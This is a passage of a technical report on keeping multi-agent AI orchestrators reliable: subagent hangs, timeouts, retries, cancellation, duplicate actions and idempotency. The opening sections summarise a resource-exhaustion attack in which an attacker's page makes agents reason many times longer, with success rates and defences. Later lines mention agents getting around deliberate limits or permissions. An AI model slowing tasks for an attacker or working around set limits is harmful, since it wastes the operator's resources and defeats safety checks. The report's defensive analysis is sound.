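The researchers tested shopping, email and operating-system agents, with 50 tasks in each setting. The table shows some of the results for runs where the agent opened the attacker's page.

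| Model and agent | Usual time | Time under attack | Increase in reasoning tokens | Accuracy, usual and under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shopping | 18 s | 170 s | 5.1× | 92%, 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, shopping | 28 s | 310 s | 9.1× | 96%, 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, shopping | 30 s | 325 s | 9.7× | 95%, 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, operating system | 38 s | 360 s | 10.8× | 95%, 96% |

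The small rises in accuracy are within sampling error. The attack was less reliable against closed models, whose internal workings the researchers could not inspect. They estimate that the whole sequence succeeded 75 to 87 percent of the time on four open models, but 30 to 48 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they developed the texts on Llama and reused them unchanged on closed models, the sequence succeeded 21 to 26 percent of the time.

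Every run ended within minutes, so none of these agents hung. But an orchestrator waits for its slowest subagent, so if one member of a group takes 325 seconds instead of 30, the whole group takes about 11 times as long. The slow subagent also occupies its slot the whole time. If an attacker could slow every task this much, six slots would together finish fewer tasks than one normally does.

The study counts an agent's early failure as a success for the defence, because the agent then stops using resources. That makes sense for whoever pays for the computing, but is less helpful to an orchestrator that needs the result. If a time limit ends a security review after two minutes, the attacker has still prevented the review. A later section considers what should happen when the slowed subagent is a safety check.

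Li and colleagues measured two defences on the Llama shopping agent. One discarded material that looked irrelevant to the task. At a fairly strict setting, it reduced the attack's success rate from 87 to 48 percent, but the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 95 to 64 percent. The other ended a run if any step used unusually many reasoning tokens. At one setting, it reduced the attack's success rate to 58 percent, but it also stopped 28 percent of ordinary tasks.

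Attacks that escaped the second defence still increased reasoning about ninefold. They escaped because the extra work was spread over many steps, none of which looked extreme. This suggests limiting total reasoning across the whole task. The researchers argue that a tight limit would cut off legitimate long tasks, while a loose one would let slower attacks through. They did not measure how well a total limit works.

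### How OWASP classifies these failures

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes lists of security risks that companies often use as checklists. Its list for agentic applications, which drew on more than 100 experts, includes an entry on cascading failures (OWASP, 2025). According to the security company Tenable (2025), the entry covers a single error or false signal that spreads from one agent to others and does more damage as it goes. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* gives the example of an orchestrator that sends a tainted software release to all its connected agents.

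On OWASP's agentic list, resource exhaustion is part of a broader entry, tool misuse, which includes loops and runaway use of outside services, according to Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*. OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models gives it its own entry, "unbounded consumption", which CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes as uncontrolled use of a model that leads to high costs or denial of service. That entry rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 edition, which SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* attributes partly to the growing use of agents.

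The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* fits unbounded consumption well, but an ordinary hang fits none of these entries as neatly. A security reviewer that silently stops sends no false signal and may use almost no resources. The harm comes from the orchestrator continuing to wait. A company could therefore guard against tainted outputs and runaway bills, as the lists recommend, and still have a join with no time limit.

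PointGuard AI recommends, among other measures against cascading failures, a circuit breaker between the agent that plans the work and the agents that carry it out. The breaker stops requests to a component after repeated failures. It could also help with hung subagents, but only if the developer makes it count a missing reply as a failure.

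## How long should an orchestrator wait?

The longer an orchestrator waits, the more time it can waste on subagents that have hung, but a shorter limit makes it more likely to stop subagents that were about to finish. In the 1980s and 1990s, computer scientists studying networks of ordinary programs explained why it is so hard to tell a hung program from a slow one.

### Why a slow process looks like a dead one

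If a subagent runs on the same machine as the harness and its process exits, the operating system reports the exit and the harness can act at once. Over a network, the harness may get no such report. If the orchestrator knew that every working subagent replies within an hour, it could conclude after an hour of silence that the subagent had stopped running. Without a known limit, the reply may still come, however long the orchestrator has waited.

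*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) shows how much trouble this causes for consensus, in which several processes (running programs) each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one value. Databases face this problem when the machines that handled a transaction must either all save its results or all discard them. The paper assumes a network that never loses a message but can delay one for any length of time. The processes have no shared clock, so they can't use timeouts, and they can't detect when another process has died.

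Under these assumptions, no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process might stop. The proof first shows that some starting position leaves the outcome open. The possible starting positions can be arranged in a line so that each differs from the next in the value of a single process. If every position had a fixed outcome, a position that always leads to 0 would be next to one that always leads to 1. If the process that differs between them never runs, the others have the same information in both positions, so they must make the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.

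The proof then shows that the outcome can stay undecided forever. While both outcomes are still possible, for any message awaiting delivery, some order of events delivers that message and leaves both outcomes possible. If this keeps repeating, every message arrives but no process ever decides. This can happen even when no process dies, because a protocol that must survive a death can't wait for a message from every process.

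The release orchestrator can decide alone to stop waiting for a security review, so it doesn't need consensus. The theorem's assumption that a slow process looks the same as a dead one applies here more than the theorem itself does. The theorem matters when the orchestrator and a subagent must agree on something, such as whether a release went out. Fischer and colleagues cautioned that their result doesn't make such problems unsolvable in practice, but shows that designers need realistic assumptions about timing, or weaker guarantees. A timeout is one such timing assumption, and it can be wrong.

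### Failure detectors

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, assigned the guess about whether a process has crashed to a separate component, the failure detector. It keeps a list of processes it suspects of having crashed, and can later remove a process from the list. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that crashes. Accuracy limits how often it suspects processes that are still working. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A detector can be complete by suspecting every process, while an orchestrator without a timeout is accurate only because it never suspects any subagent.

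Chandra and Toueg defined eight classes of detector by combining two versions of completeness with four of accuracy. In the weakest class, each crashed process must eventually be permanently suspected by at least one working process, and all working processes must eventually stop suspecting at least one particular working process. The detector may keep making mistakes about the others. This is enough to reach consensus if a majority of the processes keep working.

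They also outlined a way to build one. Every process regularly sends an "is-alive" message, usually called a heartbeat. If a process receives no heartbeat from another within the timeout, it suspects that the other has crashed. If a heartbeat arrives later, the waiting process withdraws the suspicion and lengthens its timeout for that sender. This can fail on a network with no time bounds, where delays might keep growing, but in many real systems the timeout eventually becomes long enough.

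An orchestrator could lengthen its time limit in the same way whenever a report arrives from a subagent it had given up on. The limit would need a maximum, because an attack like OTora, which slows agents without stopping them, could otherwise push it up for every later task.

If an orchestrator wrongly suspects that a subagent has failed, the only harm should be a delay. Chandra and Toueg designed their consensus algorithm so that a malfunctioning failure detector may keep processes from deciding, but never makes them decide on different values. Similarly, a false timeout may delay a software release, but it should never lead the orchestrator to publish code that nobody has reviewed.

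The theory covers crashes, in which a process stops for good. A subagent that searches endlessly for a missing file hasn't crashed, and it could keep sending heartbeats while it searches.

### What to watch while waiting

A total timeout is the only common method that ends every kind of hang, because it doesn't depend on what the subagent is doing. For the same reason, it's slow. If the limit is 40 minutes and the connection stalls after one minute, the orchestrator waits 39 more for nothing. A timeout can also fail if the timer runs inside the program that is stuck. Bernstein's *Orchestrator hardening primitives* describes this weakness in its orchestrator for programming agents. The orchestrator checks deadlines on each pass through its main loop, so a task that blocks the loop also blocks the check.

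An idle timeout detects a silent subagent sooner. *feat(#2109): harness-side idle watchdog to bail on anthropic api stall storms* describes a typical design from one small project. The timer restarts with every line of output, so a long turn can continue while it is still producing text. If there is no output for the full timeout period, the harness pauses for 60 seconds by default and puts the work back in the queue. Like any idle timeout, it doesn't catch a subagent that keeps producing output but never finishes.

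A working subagent can go several minutes without output, for example while a test suite runs or while the model generates reasoning before its answer. A developer therefore has to set the idle limit above the longest silence in healthy work, or stop the timer during tool calls and give those calls their own limits.

Heartbeats show only that the part of the program that sends them is running. When the opencode subagent's connection stalled for an hour, its program was still turning its spinner and could have sent heartbeats throughout. Claude Code has had a related problem with model replies, which it monitors with two watchdogs. One looks for events in the reply, and the other looks for any data, including the pings that keep a connection open. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, versions before 2.1.222 didn't run the second watchdog on connections through a gateway, so the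 first could report a stall while pings were still arriving. Pings are evidence that the connection works, but not that the model is about to answer.

A progress check tests whether a subagent has produced results. Bernstein records the latest commit (a saved set of changes to the code) before it starts an agent and checks for a newer one after the agent exits. If the agent reports success but has committed nothing, Bernstein resumes it once and asks it to commit the work or explain why it had nothing to commit. This check runs only after the agent exits, so it can't detect a hang. A developer could run a similar check every few minutes, for example by counting how many of the changed files a reviewer has covered. It is hard to find a measure that suits the task, because a security reviewer may produce no commits and a confused subagent can commit useless changes for hours.

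| Method | Stalled connection | Endless searching | Unseen request for approval | Result lost on its way back | Healthy work it may interrupt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total timeout | Ends it, late | Ends it, late | Ends it, late | Ends it, late | Long tasks |
| Idle timeout | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it | Long silent steps |
| Heartbeat | Misses it if the program still runs | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it if the program still runs | Little, unless the network delays heartbeats |
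| Progress check | Detects it | Detects it if the search yields nothing measurable | Detects it | May find the finished work | Work with no visible result until the end |

Most orchestrators should probably have at least an idle timeout and a total timeout. The idle timeout ends silent hangs within minutes, and the total timeout stops a subagent that keeps working without finishing. Requests for approval are a special case because the person may be away, and a later section covers how long to wait for them.

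### Choosing a number

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that healthy security reviews take a median of 4 minutes and that their run times are log-normal with sigma 1. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Most runs are short and a few are very long. With these values, about two-thirds of healthy reviews take between 1.5 and 11 minutes, and the average is 6.6 minutes. The share of healthy runs that exceed a limit of L minutes is:

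1 − Φ(ln(L / 4))

Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. For a 10-minute limit, ln(10 / 4) is 0.916 and the share is 18 percent. The last column of the table is calculated assuming that 1 percent of all reviews hang.

| Total limit | Healthy reviews it interrupts | Chance that a review which reaches the limit has hung |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 18% | 5% |
| 20 minutes | 5.4% | 16% |
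| 30 minutes | 2.2% | 32% |
| 41 minutes | 1% | 50% |
| 88 minutes | 0.1% | 91% |

A review usually takes four minutes, but 19 of every 20 reviews stopped by a ten-minute timeout would have finished if the orchestrator had kept waiting. With a 41-minute timeout, about half of the stopped reviews would have finished.

False timeouts accumulate at a join, just as hangs do. If an orchestrator waits for 20 subagents with these run times, a 10-minute limit will interrupt at least one healthy subagent in 98 percent of jobs, and a 41-minute limit will do so in 18 percent. Reducing this to 1 percent would require a limit of about 107 minutes.

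Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends the same reasoning for calls between its services. Engineers choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1 percent, and set the timeout at the duration that only that share of calls exceeds. This went wrong in one system the article describes. Its timeout of about 20 milliseconds was normally long enough, but a few calls timed out after each deployment because the timer included setting up a secure connection, which happened only on the first call. A subagent's first task could time out for a similar reason if its harness has to start up or download a repository first.

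Agent developers may have too few records for this method. In 1,000 healthy runs, only about one will fall in the slowest 0.1 percent, so a developer with a few hundred runs would do better to aim for 1 percent. Existing limits also distort the records. If the orchestrator has always stopped reviews at 10 minutes, its logs contain no review longer than that, and a 10-minute limit will look ample. The developer would have to raise the limit for a while to see how long reviews really take. Different tasks also need separate records, since a limit that suits the release notes could interrupt most security reviews.

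Very long limits can also cause healthy requests to fail. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on keeping large services running, describes a service that receives 1,000 requests per second and can handle 1,000 at a time. Each request normally takes a tenth of a second. If 5 percent of requests never complete and each holds its place for 100 seconds, those requests alone need 5,000 places, and about 80 percent of all requests fail. The chapter advises against limits several orders of magnitude longer than the average request. By that standard, 41 minutes is reasonable for reviews that average 6.6 minutes.

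### Fitting limits inside one another

A time limit for one subagent is useful only if it fits within the time available for the whole job. Suppose a release must be ready in 30 minutes and the orchestrator needs 3 minutes to combine the reports. The remaining 27 minutes are enough for two 13-minute attempts at the security review, with a 1-minute pause between them in which a brief fault might clear.

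Whether a second attempt is worthwhile depends on why reviews are slow. It will often be quicker if each attempt's run time is a fresh draw from the distribution above, but just as slow as the first if the delay comes from the size of the change. The table compares the chance of having no review after 27 minutes, again assuming that 1 percent of attempts hang.

| Plan | Each attempt's run time is a fresh draw | The task fixes the run time |
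| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt of 27 minutes | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Two attempts of 13 minutes, 1 minute apart | 1.6% | 12% |
| A second attempt at minute 14 while the first continues | 0.5% | 2.9% |

The usual plan of stopping and retrying is not the best of the three plans in either column, and for large tasks it fails three times as often as simply waiting. The last plan resembles what Google calls a hedged request, in which the caller sends a second copy of a slow request and cancels the slower copy. It uses more tokens, and it suits a reviewer that only reads code, because two subagents editing the same files could do damage.

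When subagents start further subagents, a shared deadline keeps their time limits consistent. In Google's example, server A allows 30 seconds for a request and spends 7 before it calls server B, so B has 23 seconds. B spends 4 and calls server C, which has 19. Without a shared deadline, A might allow 10 seconds and B might use 8 of them, then call C with a fixed limit of 20. If C starts on the request 5 seconds later, it still has 15 seconds left under its own limit, but A stopped waiting 3 seconds ago.

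The same fault is easy to create with agents, since an orchestrator may have a 30-minute deadline while its subagent runs a scanner with a 60-minute limit. An orchestrator can write the deadline into the task, but a model may not keep track of time while it works, so the harness should enforce it. The chapter suggests passing down slightly less time than remains, to leave time for the reply. It also allows exceptions, such as letting a long job that periodically saves its progress reach its next save before it checks the deadline.

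Bernstein emits a warning when a task nears its deadline and marks the task as failed when the deadline passes. The warning could give a subagent time to return a partial review. Bernstein also records deadline failures separately from other errors and notifies the next agent that the previous one ran out of time. The next attempt can then use a different model or a smaller piece of the task, because an unchanged retry would probably run late again.

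### How retries multiply

Suppose an orchestrator tries each subtask up to three times. Each subagent's harness also tries its model request three times, and so does the gateway that forwards the request to the model provider. If the provider is down, one subtask can cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. If each call waits 5 minutes before it fails, the subtask finally fails after 2 hours and 15 minutes, even without pauses between attempts.

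In Google's example, three layers each make four attempts, so one user click leads to 64 attempts on a database. Amazon describes five layers with three attempts each, which multiply the load by 243. The extra calls arrive when the database is already overloaded, so they can keep it from recovering.

Amazon usually retries operations that use few resources at only one layer. For agents, the lowest layer seems the best place to handle connection faults. Repeating one model request preserves the subagent's work so far, whereas restarting the subagent can repeat dozens of requests. The orchestrator would then retry only when the layers below have failed and stopped retrying, so it needs an error message that makes this clear. A deadline also helps, because it ends the attempts at every layer, however many remain.

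Both companies recommend waiting longer after each failed attempt and adding a random amount to each wait. At a join, the random amount spreads out the retries. If an outage stops 20 subagents at the same moment, their timeouts will expire together, and without the random amount all 20 will retry at once.

An orchestrator can also cap total retries. Google suggests a limit for each process, such as 60 retries per minute, after which requests fail instead of being retried. Amazon prefers a similar limit over a circuit breaker because it found that circuit breakers make a system behave in two distinct ways, which is hard to test, and can considerably lengthen recovery. PointGuard AI recommends circuit breakers for agents to contain bad output as well as overload, so an orchestrator might reasonably use both a retry cap and a circuit breaker.

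### Limits in current products

Most of these settings date from 2026 and change often.

| Product | What the limit covers | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Silence during a model's reply | 5 minutes, then a retry |
| Claude Code | Subagent that stalls partway through a reply | 10 minutes, then an error |
| Claude Code | Request to the model | 10 minutes |
| Claude Code | Shell command | 2 minutes; the model can ask for up to 10 |
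| Claude Code | Background command that a subagent started | 60 minutes |
| Codex | One call to the waiting tool | 30 seconds; up to 1 hour |
| Codex | Each subagent in a spreadsheet batch | 30 minutes |
| OpenClaw | Ordinary tool call | 90 seconds; up to 10 minutes |
| OpenClaw | One attempt at a whole run | 48 hours |

According to its release notes, Anthropic had introduced the 10-minute limit on stalled subagents by April 2026 so that they would fail with a clear error instead of hanging silently. That summer, it turned on the 5-minute watchdog for every model provider. Users can lengthen the watchdog's limit but can't set it below five minutes. Anthropic explains that a shorter limit would cut off healthy replies, because models pause for extended thinking and proxies (network intermediaries) hold back data.

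Some time limits serve purposes other than catching hangs. Since 4 November 2026, Claude Code has moved any shell command run by a background subagent into the background after 3 minutes. According to Anthropic (2026), this is because the prompt cache could expire while the subagent waited for the command. The cache is a stored copy of the processed conversation that makes the next request cheaper.

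Codex's waiting tool limits how long the orchestrator waits, but the subagent keeps running after the wait ends. OpenAI's *Multi-agents* presents the tool's one-hour maximum as useful for monitoring long jobs. An expired call shows only that the subagent hasn't finished, and the orchestrator can call the tool again. In spreadsheet batches, the 30-minute limit applies to the subagents themselves, and users can change it for each batch.

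OpenClaw, an agent program that can use Codex, sets its time limits in layers. According to OpenClaw's *Codex timeouts and turn settlement*, several kinds of tool call get 30 seconds beyond the time they requested, for setup and completion. The layer outside the tool then waits another 30 seconds so that the result can reach Codex. If a tool times out, OpenClaw returns an error to Codex and the turn continues. The outer layer must wait longer than the inner one, or it would time out just before a useful error message arrived. OpenClaw calculates these limits by adding to the time a tool needs, whereas Google's deadlines are calculated by subtracting from the time available to the whole job. Adding gives each tool enough time, but an overall limit is needed to keep the total from growing too large.

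OpenClaw limits each attempt to 48 hours, and progress doesn't extend the limit. Its developers have retired the idle timeouts for Codex turns, reasoning that neither silence nor a message that looks complete proves that a turn has finished. They now rely on Codex to notice a dead connection. This avoids ending healthy turns by mistake, but if Codex fails to notice a hang, OpenClaw could wait two days for a task that normally takes minutes. Users with shorter tasks should therefore set a shorter limit.

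A time limit of 0 has different effects in different products. It removes OpenClaw's limit on a run, but for subagents' background commands in Claude Code it restores the 60-minute default. Claude Code's limit on model requests also has a maximum of about 25 days, and an administrator who enters a larger number to switch off the limit would make requests fail immediately.

### The complaint that limits are too short

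Users who have watched a subagent hang want shorter timeouts, while others lose good work because their timeouts are already too short. According to Trellis' *v0.5.0-rc.5* (2026), the toolkit raised the minimum timeout for Codex's waiting tool from 10 seconds to 8 minutes in May 2026, so that the orchestrator would wait while its subagents worked. It also told orchestrators never to cancel or replace a subagent that hasn't finished, and to raise the timeout before judging one to be stuck.

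The run times from the earlier example help explain the complaint. After 30 seconds, the tool's default wait, 98 percent of healthy reviews would still be running. An orchestrator that treated that timeout as a failure would almost always be wrong, and might start a second reviewer while the first was still reading. After 8 minutes, 24 percent would still be running.

The longer minimum seems sensible, but the ban on cancelling goes too far, because an orchestrator that obeyed it literally would never cancel a subagent that had really hung. Trellis has also seen the opposite error, when the orchestrator kept waiting for two research subagents that had already finished.

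Orchestrators can avoid both errors by setting the length of each wait separately from the subagent's time limits. When an 8-minute wait expires, the orchestrator can check whether the subagent has finished, whether it has been active recently and whether it has saved any results. If nothing looks wrong, the orchestrator waits again. It gives up only when the subagent reaches its idle limit or its total limit of, say, 41 minutes.

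## What is left running after the orchestrator stops waiting?

A timeout ends the orchestrator's wait, but the subagent may keep calling tools, editing files or spending money. A subagent left running this way is an orphan. Some products leave orphans running on purpose, as Codex does when a call to its waiting tool expires.

Many orphaned subagents are healthy, because a short timeout mostly catches subagents that are slow rather than stuck. If the orchestrator leaves them running, they finish their work. This does little harm when a subagent only reads code, but it is dangerous when the subagent makes payments or changes files, because the orchestrator has probably started a replacement to do the same work.

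### How a task gets done twice

Suppose the software company also uses an orchestrator to pay its invoices, with a limit of 10 minutes for each.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 9:00 | The orchestrator gives an invoice to subagent A |
| 9:08 | A sends the payment to the bank, whose reply is delayed |
| 9:10 | The orchestrator times out and gives the invoice to subagent B |
| 9:12 | B checks the invoice, finds it still marked as unpaid, and pays it |
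| 9:15 | The bank's reply reaches A, which marks the invoice as paid and reports success |

The bank makes both payments, even though A did what it was asked and B checked first. The orchestrator has stopped listening to A, so its records show only one payment. The company may not discover the other until somebody reads the bank statement.

If payments took as long as the security reviews in the earlier example, and the orchestrator never stopped its orphans, the company would pay about 18 of every 100 invoices twice. A 41-minute limit would cut that to about one. A subagent that hangs after sending a payment can also cause a duplicate.

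When subagents write files, the damage usually comes from a late result overwriting newer work. For example, subagent A stalls while writing the release notes, so the orchestrator starts B, which writes a better version that mentions a last-minute fix. Twenty minutes later, A's connection recovers and A saves its old draft over B's file. The file's timestamp now makes the outdated draft look like the latest version.

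### Asking the subagent to stop

The orchestrator can send a cancellation request when it stops waiting. It then needs to check whether the work has stopped, but many acknowledgements confirm only that the request arrived.

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification dates from 28 July 2026. According to MCP's *Cancellation* (2026), clients should set a timeout on every request and cancel the request when the timeout expires. They may restart the timer whenever a progress report arrives, but should always enforce a maximum wait.

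In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client cancels a request to a local tool server by sending it a message. Over the web, the client closes the stream on which it expected the reply, and the server must treat this as a cancellation. MCP's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) adds that the server should stop work as soon as practical and must send nothing more about the request. Neither method includes an acknowledgement. A server may ignore a cancellation if the work has finished or can't be cancelled, and a client should ignore any response that arrives late. After cancelling a payment, an orchestrator can't learn from MCP whether the payment reached the bank.

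A server may also accept a cancellation that it can't carry out. MCP's toolkit for the Ruby programming language doesn't stop a tool by force, according to its guide, Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*. A long-running tool has to check regularly whether the client has cancelled, and exit if so. A tool stuck waiting for a network reply may never reach its next check, so cancelling may not stop it.

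MCP's tasks, which are for long-running work, have their own cancellation request. The server must reply with an empty acknowledgement, but Model Context Protocol explains that it's up to the server whether and when to stop, so a task can continue after the acknowledgement and end as "completed". The protocol lets the client delete its records of a task as soon as it has sent the request. For a payment this would be a mistake, because the task's final status may be the only sign that the money went out. The orchestrator should keep polling for a while, but it can't poll forever, because a task may have a time-to-live, after which the server can delete the record without having to stop the work.

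Agent2Agent gives the caller more information. In version 1.0, the server tries to cancel the task and returns it with its updated state, though A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that success is not guaranteed. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, lists nine states: the two interrupted states described earlier, two for active tasks ("submitted" and "working"), four that end a task ("completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected"), and a placeholder. If the task has already ended, the cancellation request returns an error, so the orchestrator can tell that the request came too late. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes the operation only as "Cancels a task in progress", which might lead a developer who read nothing else to expect more than the protocol promises.

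| | Ordinary MCP call over the web | MCP task | Agent2Agent task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply to a cancellation | None | Empty acknowledgement | The task's updated state, or an error |
| If the connection drops by accident | The server must treat it as a cancellation | The client can resume polling | The task continues, and the caller can reconnect |
| Can the caller list its tasks? | Not applicable | No | Yes |

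The difference in the middle row can surprise a developer who uses both protocols. Disconnecting cancels an ordinary MCP call, but it leaves an Agent2Agent task running with nothing waiting for the result.

The last row matters when a reply gets lost. In both protocols the server creates the task's identifier, and a caller that never received it can't cancel the task. An Agent2Agent caller can look for the task by listing its tasks. MCP's July revision removed the listing operation, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), so a client could have a task running whose identifier it doesn't have and can't look up. The change improves security, because a badly restricted list could have exposed one caller's tasks to another.

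### Killing the process, and a timeout that failed to

If the subagent runs on a machine that the harness controls, the harness can end it without its cooperation. The harness usually first sends a signal that lets the subagent's program clean up and exit. If the program is still running a few seconds later, the harness sends a second signal that the program can't ignore.

A subagent is seldom a single process. It may have started a shell, which started a test runner, which started a browser. If the harness kills only the first process, the rest can keep running, as in the Codex hang described earlier. The harness should therefore end the whole process tree. This is easiest if each subagent runs in its own container, because stopping the container ends everything inside it.

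A developer's post, *When gtimeout Doesn't*, describes a case from March 2026 in which a time limit apparently failed to stop an agent. The developer was using the Copilot CLI, a programming assistant, to run rounds of eight agents in parallel. Each agent ran inside gtimeout, a standard utility that was set to end the command after 90 minutes. In one round, seven agents finished within 20 minutes. The eighth was still there after 92 minutes, using no processor time. A separate monitor that ran every 10 minutes found it and killed it directly, and the round finished a minute later.

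The agent ran several layers below gtimeout, and gtimeout's signal may not have passed through all of them. This explanation from the post fits better than the developer's other suspicion, that the agent was waiting for a network reply that never came and the signal stayed in a queue until the wait ended. The monitor ended the process with the same kind of signal, so the process was able to receive one. The developer tested neither explanation, and neither accounts for another agent that was still busy 37 minutes after its limit. The shorter overruns, of two to six minutes, might partly reflect different start times, since the monitor timed the round and gtimeout timed each agent.

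The post reports four stuck agents and four kills in 28 rounds, but its table shows six agents over the limit and five killed. If every round had eight agents, there were five hangs in 224 runs, a rate of 2.2 percent. Counts of how often agents hang are rare, though this one comes from one person's setup. Three of the five hung in the same round, which suggests a shared cause.

The developer kept the monitor and didn't fix the wrapper, partly because the monitor logs every kill. Using a monitor outside the stuck program is sensible, but the wrapper still needs fixing. One option in the post, gtimeout's "foreground" mode, could make things worse because it doesn't time out the command's child processes.

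Killing every process can't recall a payment request that the bank has already received, and it may leave a half-written file or a lock that no running program will release. A harness also can't kill a process on another company's server; it can only request cancellation.

### Leases and numbered tokens

An orchestrator can also limit how long a subagent may use a resource. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed this in *Leases* (1989) for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. The server gives each computer a lease, which lets it rely on its copy for a fixed period. The server needs every leaseholder's approval before it changes a file. If a leaseholder has crashed, the server waits for that lease to expire, so the crash delays the change but never leaves a computer relying on an outdated copy. Shorter leases reduce the delay, but computers have to renew them more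 often.

An orchestrator could give subagent A a 60-second lease on the release notes and renew it every 20 seconds. When the orchestrator gives up on A, it stops renewing the lease, which expires within a minute so that subagent B can start. The orchestrator should control the renewals itself, because if A's own program renewed the lease automatically, it might keep doing so while the agent was stuck, just as it might keep sending heartbeats.

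A lease works only if its holder stops writing before it expires. Agent A might check its lease, spend two minutes composing an edit, and then save the file after the lease has expired. A slow clock on A's machine can also make it write too late. The harness can shorten the time between check and write by checking the lease right before each write, but the write can still be delayed on its way to the file server.

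Numbered tokens prevent this problem. Each new lease has a higher number than the last, and the subagent must include its number in every write. If A has number 7 and B has number 8, the file server accepts B's write and records the 8. When A's draft arrives with a 7, the server refuses it, regardless of A's clock or whether A still treats its lease as valid.

The server can reject A's write only after it has received number 8. If A's write arrives before B's first one, the server accepts it. Tokens stop old work from replacing new work, but they wouldn't have stopped the second invoice payment. To prevent that, the bank would have needed to know that both requests were for the same invoice. Tokens also require the resource to check the numbers, which a company can arrange for its own file server but probably not for its bank. The error message for a rejected write should state clearly that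 another worker has taken over the task, because an agent that receives only a vague error may treat it as an obstacle and look for another way to save the file.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotent action has the same effect whether a system does it once or several times. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but sending money isn't. A service can make a transfer idempotent with an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to the request. The service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of sending the money again.

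For the invoice, the orchestrator should create the key before starting A, save it, and give the same key to B. If each subagent created its own key, the bank would treat the requests as two unrelated payments. The key should identify the invoice, not the attempt. It is better for the harness to attach the key than to instruct the model to do it, since a model can omit or alter it.

Neither agent protocol guarantees this protection. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it. The July revision arguably made idempotency more important by removing the option of resuming a broken response stream, so a client that loses its connection has to send the request again under a new identifier. If the tool acted before the connection broke, the second request can repeat the action,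 because the new identifier doesn't show the server that the request is a repeat.

The revision also allows any copy of a server to handle any request, which Model Context Protocol (2026) presents as a way to run servers without shared storage. A tool that makes payments still needs shared storage, because the copy that handles the second request must be able to find the key from the first. Developers can let an MCP tool accept such a key as an ordinary argument.

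In Agent2Agent, the caller gives each message an identifier. A2A Protocol allows the receiving agent to use it to detect duplicates, but doesn't require this. A caller that resends a message should keep the original identifier, but it can rely on the identifier only if it knows that the other agent checks for duplicates. Agent2Agent can also post updates to a web address that the caller registers, and Ghumare advises recipients to assume that some will arrive twice. An orchestrator that started the next step on every "completed" notice would sometimes start it twice.

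An idempotency key prevents duplicates only within one service. If the original subagent pays by bank transfer and its replacement uses the company's credit card, neither service will detect the duplicate. Ordinary programs usually repeat a failed action exactly, but a replacement agent may choose a different route, so the orchestrator should specify the payment method as well as the key. Services also tend to delete keys after a while, so a later retry counts as a new request.

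### Separate working copies

When subagents edit files, the orchestrator can give each one its own copy of the project. A and B then can't overwrite each other's work, and nothing reaches the shared version until the orchestrator merges it. If A finishes after its replacement, its work sits in a folder that the orchestrator can inspect or delete. The developer with the failed timeout did something similar: each agent wrote its changes separately, and a later step merged them. According to the post, killing the stuck agents lost no data.

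The orchestrator has to record which attempt it currently accepts. The Agent2Agent protocol helps a little, because a task that has ended can't restart and every new attempt gets its own identifier. But it leaves the caller to track which version of a result is the latest, according to the A2A Project. An orchestrator that merges whatever arrives last would bring back the original problem.

Separate copies protect only what the orchestrator copies. If both subagents run their tests against the same database, they can still corrupt each other's data. Working in separate folders also doesn't stop either one from sending an email.

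### When the effect can't be prevented

Where none of this is possible, the company can sometimes undo the effect with a compensating action, such as a refund for the second payment or a new release that withdraws a faulty one. A compensating action can also hang or run twice, so a refund needs its own idempotency key. Compensation also depends on somebody noticing the duplicate, which is a good reason to log late reports even when the orchestrator doesn't use them.

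Compensation seldom restores the original situation. A refund may take days and may not include the fees. Customers can install a faulty release before the company withdraws it. If an agent emails a password to the wrong person, the agent can apologize and the company can change the password, but someone may already have used it.

After a timeout on such an action, the orchestrator should first stop A and confirm that it has stopped, then check with the bank whether the payment exists, and start B only if it doesn't. If the orchestrator checked first, A could still pay after the check. A request that A sent just before it stopped may still be on its way, so B should use the same idempotency key as A if the bank supports one. If the bank has no such keys and can't confirm what it received, the orchestrator should leave the invoice for a person, since a late payment is usually easier to put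 right than a double one.

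## What goes wrong when the orchestrator continues without the result?

After the orchestrator stops the hung security reviewer, it still has no security review. If it continues with the release anyway, something else takes the review's place, planned or not. The table lists five common substitutes.

| Substitute | In the release example | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence, read as "nothing found" | No report arrives, so the orchestrator records no weaknesses | Nobody has reviewed the code |
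| An error message or fragment, read as a result | The orchestrator files "usage limit reached" as the security report | Later steps treat the review as complete |
| Old data | The orchestrator reuses the previous version's review | The new version changes the login page |
| Another model or tool | A smaller model does the review | It misses more, or gets around a limit that somebody set on purpose |
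| The orchestrator's own work | The orchestrator reviews the code itself | It has wider permissions than the reviewer, or the reviewer stopped for a good reason |

Old data, another model's output or the orchestrator's own work can be an acceptable substitute for the missing result, but silence or an error message can't, because neither contains any information about the code.

### Silence read as "nothing found"

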